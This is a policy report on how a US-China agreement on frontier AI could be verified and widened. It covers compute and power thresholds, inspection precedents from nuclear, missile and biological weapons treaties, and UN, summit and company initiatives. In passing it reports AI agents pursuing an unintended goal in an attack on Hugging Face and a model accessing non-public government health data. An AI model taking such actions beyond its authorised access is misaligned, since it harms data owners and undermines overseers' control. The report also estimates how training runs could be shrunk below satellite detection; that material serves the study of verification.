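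Companies have begun testing some verification methods. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot system for re-running jobs on a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes both its failures and its successes. These trials are small, and the descriptions come from the companies that build the technology. IFP found in 2026 that none of the main technical methods was mature.

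### How visible is a very large training run?

Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10^27 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, performs about 3.46 × 10^21 operations. The number of chips needed is therefore:

10^27 / (3.46 × 10^21) ≈ 290,000

At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 400 megawatts, 40 times the level at which satellites reliably find data centres.

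The H100 roughly fits these assumptions. It can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at the usual precision, and Parshall assumes that a long run reaches 40 percent of a chip's maximum. Parshall estimates that an H100 uses about 1 kilowatt in practice, or 1.6 kilowatts with cooling, which would raise the total to about 460 megawatts. Nvidia's newer B200 does the work of more than two H100s, so about 130,000 would be enough, and they would draw roughly 300 megawatts.

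A project of this size would be hard to hide, but a developer could make it smaller by using less precise arithmetic and taking about two years. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts could then complete the same number of operations. Satellites could probably still find the chips if they were all in one place.

Better training methods will weaken this kind of monitoring. Parshall estimates that developers need about a third as much computing each year to get the same result. If that continued, an ability that now takes 400 megawatts for 100 days to train would take about 45 megawatts in two years and 5 in four. By then, governments would have to lower the limit from 10^27 to about 10^25 to cover the same ability. At the 10^24 limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a forbidden run would need only about 290 H100s and 0.4 megawatts, well below what satellites can reliably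 identify.

Distributed training divides a run among several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanges updates with the others, so the sites don't need the extremely fast connections found inside a data centre. Parshall finds that splitting a run this way usually adds little to the total computing required, unless there are many sites with limited memory and slow connections. Inspectors might have to recognise several ordinary-looking buildings instead of one very large one.

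Computing used after the main training run may be even harder to monitor. Developers improve a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding good answers, and much of this work looks like ordinary customer use. A country could obey a limit on the main run and then make the model far more capable in data centres it had openly declared. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training of an existing model.

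*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a similar problem with research. A government could develop better methods on a small secret cluster, then use them on a large declared one. Inspectors who reviewed a run on the large cluster might notice an unfamiliar method and stop the run, but they could not prevent the secret experiments.

### Nuclear, missile and biological weapons

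Earlier agreements on dangerous technology show how much inspections can contribute to checking compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material as it moves through declared plants, and checks those accounts with visits, cameras, satellite images and environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared work. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of these tools as a possible model for AI.

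The IAEA's accounting of nuclear material is meant to detect the loss of roughly enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. After the agency missed Iraq's secret programme, governments agreed in 1997 on a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Even before then, in 1992, the agency's analysis suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. But this didn't stop North Korea from expelling the inspectors in 2002 and testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

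American and Soviet missile inspectors had an easier task, because missiles are large and countable. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them by 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched. Until 2001, each country also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. At Votkinsk in Russia, American inspectors could X-ray cargo at the exit to check that a permitted missile did not conceal part of a banned one, without touring the workshops. In 2014, long after these inspections had ended, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty, and the United States withdrew five years later.

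The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials, who suspected the truth, had no right to inspect the laboratory. Defectors revealed much of the programme from 1989 onwards, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

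Inspectors can find a data centre with 290,000 chips and watch what goes in and out, as they can with a missile factory. Counting chips resembles the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material, but a correct count is less informative with AI. Sullivan points out that the IAEA polices a fairly clear line between peaceful nuclear power and weapons, whereas the same AI model can advance science and help to cause lethal harm. Research into better training methods is more like biological research, because a small team in an ordinary building can break the rules. The Soviet biological weapons programme is also a warning against relying on whistleblowers in a closed society. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, but no senior defector exposed it until 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

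### Inspection without giving away secrets

Giving inspectors more access also gives them more opportunity to steal secrets. A visit to a data centre might expose model weights, training methods, customers' data or military work. It could also show a rival the layout of the site's power and cooling systems, which would help with sabotage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a method suitable for traffic statistics may be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

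Governments have turned down inspections for this reason before. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk without catching determined cheats.

The missile inspectors at Votkinsk avoided some of this conflict by checking only what left the factory. Harack and colleagues describe a digital equivalent. While a data centre runs a job, its equipment produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data, program and model. The code reveals nothing about the originals, but any change to them would produce a different code. The owner later sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard. Computers there confirm that the originals match the code and run the other country's tests on them. Only the test results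 leave the building, such as whether the run stayed within the limit.

Both countries would have to trust the equipment. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the complete structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese officials could therefore suspect a hidden function in an Nvidia chip, and Americans could suspect one in a Huawei chip. Simpler monitoring devices, which older factories can make, would be easier for the two countries to inspect or produce together. Spies would also have a strong reason to target the neutral data centre, since it would handle both countries' secrets.

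Some precautions are less technical. Governments could keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors would see less of it. They could also delay some checks until a company's newest methods were no longer so valuable, though this would give anyone cheating more time. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could itself centralise information and power. If a monitoring system could also switch chips off, they would consider requiring several parties to approve its use.

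### Which promises could the two countries check now?

A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would be among the easiest to check, because anyone can see when weights are published. The other government could download a model and test it, as American officials did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It would discover a violation only after people had begun to copy the weights, but it would know which company was responsible.

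Tests on a closed model are much harder to check. Each government could explain its methods and publish results, but the other could not confirm that the developer had tested the same model it released. Asia Society adds that neither government has an agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier models, so even at home it may be unclear whose results should count.

Each government could partly check whether the other was meeting a duty to report incidents. It would know whether it had been warned about an attack on its own networks, but it could not be sure of learning about an accident that stayed inside the other country.

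Satellites and intelligence could probably reveal a new site large enough to complete a run of 10^27 operations in 100 days, but they could not reliably show what an existing data centre was computing. IFP concludes that a reliable agreement today would probably need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down. A shutdown is easier to verify than a limit, because inspectors only have to confirm that the chips have no power, but it would stop the work that a limit would allow.

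The rule on military AI is the hardest to check. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the rule will work. Inspectors could examine a drone and still not know whether it would wait for a person's approval in a war. Armed forces could record who approved each attack, but showing those records to a rival would reveal how they fight. For now, each country would have to rely mainly on the other's interest in keeping people in charge.

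## How could other states, companies and international bodies take part?

The rest of the world would have to rely on that interest too. The other 191 members of the UN had no say in what Trump and Xi told each other about military AI, although a war between the two countries would hurt many of them. An agreement between two great powers might give overseers elsewhere a common minimum to build on, but it might also become a duopoly in which two governments write the rules for everyone else.

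### The duopoly objection

The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, according to UN figures in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The two governments could therefore impose a rule on most frontier development without consulting anyone else. This makes a small agreement practical, but it also worries other countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

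Even a sensible rule could favour American and Chinese companies. Suppose the two governments banned anyone from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of ability, while letting companies that already had such models sell access to them. The ban might prevent attacks, but it would also force a hospital in Kenya or a software company in Brazil to rent the best models from American or Chinese companies, on whatever terms those companies chose. Countries that rely on foreign models have also seen that access can end suddenly. In June the American government restricted foreign use of Anthropic's newest models, even by allies. Many members of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, then wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models, according to participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

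The two governments might also neglect harms that fall on other countries. An OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in 2026, but nothing published about the US-China incident channel would oblige either side to warn Australia about such an event. Other governments have different priorities too. In consultations before a UN meeting on AI in July, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building (help with computers, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. An agreement limited to catastrophic risks would leave out what many governments most wanted.

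So far, the United States and China agree on too little to govern AI as a duopoly. Rival blocs may be a more immediate problem for other countries, since each power has been recruiting members for its own AI group. A duopoly would become a more realistic danger if the two agreed on binding limits and treated them as all the AI governance the world needed.

### Starting small and admitting others

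Supporters of a small agreement can point out that large ones often start small. Participation grew from about 20 countries in the 1947 tariff talks to more than 120 in the Uruguay Round. Countries that joined late benefited from rules they had not written, and they could help change those rules.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is a less encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union did much of the drafting. Almost every country has since joined, but the treaty recognises only five as nuclear-weapon states, all of which tested a weapon before 1967. It has probably made the world safer, but it has also preserved a privilege for those five. An AI agreement could similarly privilege its founders if it let them keep models that it forbade everyone else to build.

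An agreement can also start with wide membership. Chesterman notes that human rights norms grew partly from a deliberate choice to start with undemanding commitments that many countries could join. This approach might suit rules on transparency or protecting children, but it would be too slow for a rule on dangerous model weights, because such a rule fails as soon as one capable country ignores it.

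Whether a small agreement gains new members depends on the terms it offers them. Other countries would have more reason to trust it if the founders obeyed the same limits, if any country that met published conditions could join, and if new members could vote on changes. The founders have a selfish reason to accept such terms, because as models of a given ability become cheaper to build, more countries will be able to build dangerous ones, and the founders will need their help.

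In its July analysis, Brookings suggests that US-China talks could grow into a network of specialised regulators from many countries, who would meet often and share their methods. Brookings insists that the network should have no power to regulate. The network would therefore be easy to join, but it would do little about a duopoly, because the great powers would have no common rules to obey.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

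In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly political meeting to help governments deal with AI. According to IT-Online, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve as individuals, not for any government or company. Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel.

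The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) explains how the AI panel differs from the UN's climate panel. Governments help choose the climate panel's questions and approve its summaries, and each round of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year and publishes shorter briefs in between, which get less scientific scrutiny. Developing countries wanted governments to have a small role in guiding the AI panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing it, though four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

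The UN scientific panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, after about three months of work. In it, the panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel's leaders chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

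The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief in September, on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, describes three conditions behind the attack: a goal that people had not intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The brief gives governments without their own experts a source of information about the danger other than Washington and Beijing, though it does not predict a severe loss of control. The panel's weakness is that its job is to assess existing research. It could cover this attack because outside investigators had already published a good deal about it, but it would have much less to work with if a company kept an accident secret.

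The political meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, was open to every UN member and first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, along with more than 60 ministers, though Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 members took part. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about AI adoption and economic growth.

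The meeting produced a summary written by its two chairs rather than a text negotiated by governments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the summary's four areas of growing agreement: AI has promise and risks, countries have unequal means to develop and govern it, human rights and children need protection, and no one can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to any of these. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that universal membership makes the process legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than what every member will accept.

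The second session, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, has a harder task. Its chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The centre's earlier *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed one possible result, a single framework with annexes that governments could negotiate and carry out. One annex could be a rule on dangerous model weights. But the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, so governments would have to extend it to finish such work.

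Participants in the July discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models. If they are right, an agreement between the two powers could strengthen the UN's work. One participant thought the UN could help most by coordinating existing bodies without creating new frameworks.

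### Summits, testing institutes and the Shanghai organisation

The AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India began with the dangers of frontier models, but their subject has shifted with each host. Chesterman writes that many people at the 2025 Paris summit found it more like a trade show than a meeting about managing AI, and that India emphasised sharing AI's benefits among nations. Because the summits have no permanent membership or agenda, they can include anyone, but no one has to follow up on the previous host's promises.

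The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is more specialised. It launched in November 2024 to share research on AI risks and develop better ways to test advanced models. Its first members included government institutes from a broad range of countries, but not China. The British and American institutes, which have since changed their names, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in 2026. They could do this without a Chinese member because the model's weights were public, but they would need the developer's help to test a closed Chinese model.

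China is building an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. They include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

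Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, treats the new organisation as part of a contest between China and the United States to set the world's rules for AI. Some participants in the July discussion said it was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that it had no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African members seems wrong, since about a third of the original signatories are African. The criticism about commitments is harder to judge so soon, but a founding agreement alone does not show that the members will test models or restrain their companies.

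| Body | What it does | Members | Results by early December 2026 | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assesses evidence | 40 experts | A preliminary report and a brief on the Hugging Face attack | Government representatives, by design |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discusses policy | Open to all 193 UN members | A summary by its chairs | About 30 countries, by CADE's count, and senior American officials |
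| AI summits | Bring leaders, experts and companies together | Varies with the host | The Bletchley Declaration and later statements | China from the Seoul ministers' statement, and the United States from the Paris one |
| Institute network | Shares research and testing methods | Government testing institutes | Regular contact between testers, but no common licensing rule | China |
| WAICO | Promotes cooperation and help for developing countries | At least 34 signatories | A founding agreement | The United States and its Western allies |

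Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that a network of many bodies is more resilient than a central system, because the others can keep working if one suffers a setback. But none of the five bodies can stop a company from publishing a dangerous model, so they can't back each other up on that task.

### What middle powers can use

Middle powers do not lead in frontier AI, but they have customers, suppliers and experts that the leading countries need. Their most obvious source of influence is access to their markets. The European Union can fine any developer that sells there, while a smaller country that made its own demands might lose the product. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Japan have about two billion people between them. If all four required the same safety test before a company could sell a frontier model, most developers would probably take it. Buyers can also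 choose between the two powers' models, and some companies already use Chinese models where American ones are too expensive or hard to get, or combine the two. Market rules do little to control models with published weights, because people can download them without buying anything from the developer.

Chip supply is a stronger tool, though harder to use independently. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, and Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, could in theory require buyers in either great power to meet safety conditions, but both lean towards the United States. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed its principles separately. Taiwan also depends on American weapons for its defence, so it could hardly threaten to cut off American companies.

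Some countries could gain influence by testing AI models, without making threats. Neither great power is likely to let its rival's testers examine a secret model, but both might accept a team from Singapore or Switzerland. The team would need experts, computers and a reputation for keeping secrets. In July a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their testing methods and resources. A country that joined this effort while also working with the Western institutes could compare both sides' methods and point out where their results differed.

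Small countries can negotiate together so that each one does not have to send an expert to every meeting. Natorski finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most important AI forums. A bloc of 134 developing countries negotiated jointly over AI at the UN, but even with that many members, it did not get the link it wanted between governments and the scientific panel.

Middle powers can also mediate. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July, so the two groups are not completely separate. Countries in this position could carry proposals between the blocs, host technical meetings, or ask Washington and Beijing to copy them on incident warnings that affect them. They would lose much of this influence if either great power made them choose a side.

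### Companies as participants

Companies also have power of their own in AI diplomacy, partly because governments depend on their knowledge. In June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to lunch with the G7 leaders. The UN telecommunications agency's new AI commission, which brings together heads of state and company executives, first met in July. None of the executives Tanner and colleagues name in their accounts of these two events works for a Chinese developer.

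The main American commitments include the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so the companies could choose auditors without knowing how demanding the work will be.

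Anthropic and OpenAI have also let independent evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Evaluators inside a company should see much more than an outsider who tests a finished model. However, both companies agreed voluntarily, and less careful developers have more reason to refuse.

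Both companies went further on November 30. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. If Chinese developers are eight months behind, six weeks is less than a fifth of the American lead, so the delay is unlikely to let China catch up. But the AI Futures Project, in its reply to Amodei, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

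OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that several companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work together. But he objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

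Anthropic's delay applies only to Anthropic, and no Chinese developer is known to have joined OpenAI's proposal. Chinese companies that release open-weight models would in some ways be easier to include than American ones, because anyone can measure the perplexity of those models, while outsiders have to trust Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures for their closed models. But a Chinese company that joined would have to accept a limit designed by its American rivals, and it would suspect them of choosing one that preserved their lead.

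Companies can change such promises whenever they like, unless a government enforces them. California already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If Anthropic included its promise to pause in its framework, the state could penalise it for breaking that promise, at least until the company revised the framework.

### One common rule and many overseers

A mixed design could combine agreement between the great powers with oversight shared among countries and independent evaluators. The United States and China would agree on a short common rule, such as that no company may publish the weights of a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Each country would license its own developers and could add stricter rules. Independent evaluators would test the models, and countries would recognise one another's tests so that developers didn't have to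 repeat them everywhere. Faveri and colleagues call this kind of deliberate consistency "regulatory interoperability" and say it helps trade and makes it harder for companies to seek out lenient rules.

Mutual recognition could make this shopping easier if developers chose their own testers. Take the earlier example of ten testers, nine of whom miss a dangerous model 1 percent of the time while the tenth misses it half the time. If their mistakes are independent, the results depend heavily on who does the choosing:

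| How the developer gets a tester | Chance that a dangerous model passes |
|---|---|
| It picks the most lenient one | 50% |
| The regulator draws one by lot | 5.9% |
| The regulator draws two by lot, and either can fail the model | 0.1% |

Drawing two testers would also cause more safe models to fail. If each tester failed 10 percent of safe models, the pair would fail 19 percent, so developers would need a quick way to appeal.

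The design also needs a way to deal with governments that do not enforce the rule. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models. It would check whether each country's oversight met international standards. Members would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop selling them specialised chips. The proposal borrows from aviation, where an international body audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and other countries can restrict flights from countries whose supervision falls short.

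Suppose that a company in an invented member country, Ruritania, wants to publish a powerful model:

1. Ruritania's licensing office draws two foreign evaluators by lot, and one finds that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.
2. The office forbids the company to publish the weights, but lets it sell access through its own servers with safeguards.
3. The company publishes the weights anyway. If Ruritania fines it and withdraws its licence, the country has done its duty and keeps its certificate.
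4. If Ruritania does nothing, perhaps because the company is a large employer, the certifying organisation investigates and gives it 60 days to act.
5. If it still does nothing, it loses its certificate. Other members stop buying its AI products and selling it advanced chips.

The last step would hurt every AI company in Ruritania, including those that obeyed the rule, so they would press their government to act. Suppose tolerating the company is worth $200 million to Ruritania, and losing the certificate would cost it $2 billion. By the same formula that applies to inspections, Ruritania gains from leniency only if the chance of losing the certificate is below 0.2 / (0.2 + 2), or about 9 percent. No penalty can recall the weights once they are published, so the threat works best beforehand, when Ruritania's officials are deciding how closely to watch the company.

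The certifying organisation could not license or ban a model, so it would have much less power than a world regulator. National regulators, American states and private evaluators could keep their roles. But the American government would have to answer for California's developers, and it has no mandatory licensing system. Its June 2026 order on frontier models expressly rules out licensing and sets up a voluntary scheme that gives officials up to 30 days' access before release. The government would have to change that policy, or show that liability or some other method could stop a forbidden release. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would not help to enforce promises about weapons.

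A trade ban on countries that lose their certificate would be hardest to use against the great powers. Few countries could afford to stop buying American AI products and everything made with them, and the same may soon be true of Chinese ones. If the US government thought it had only a 2 percent chance of losing its certificate, the penalty needed to deter it from breaking the rule would be 49 times what it gained by doing so. Each power would therefore have to restrain the other mainly by threatening to break the rule if the other did. Middle powers could make that threat more effective by supplying evaluators whom both sides trusted, so that neither could easily deny a violation. They could also insist on the right to test American and Chinese models as a condition of enforcing the common rule at home.
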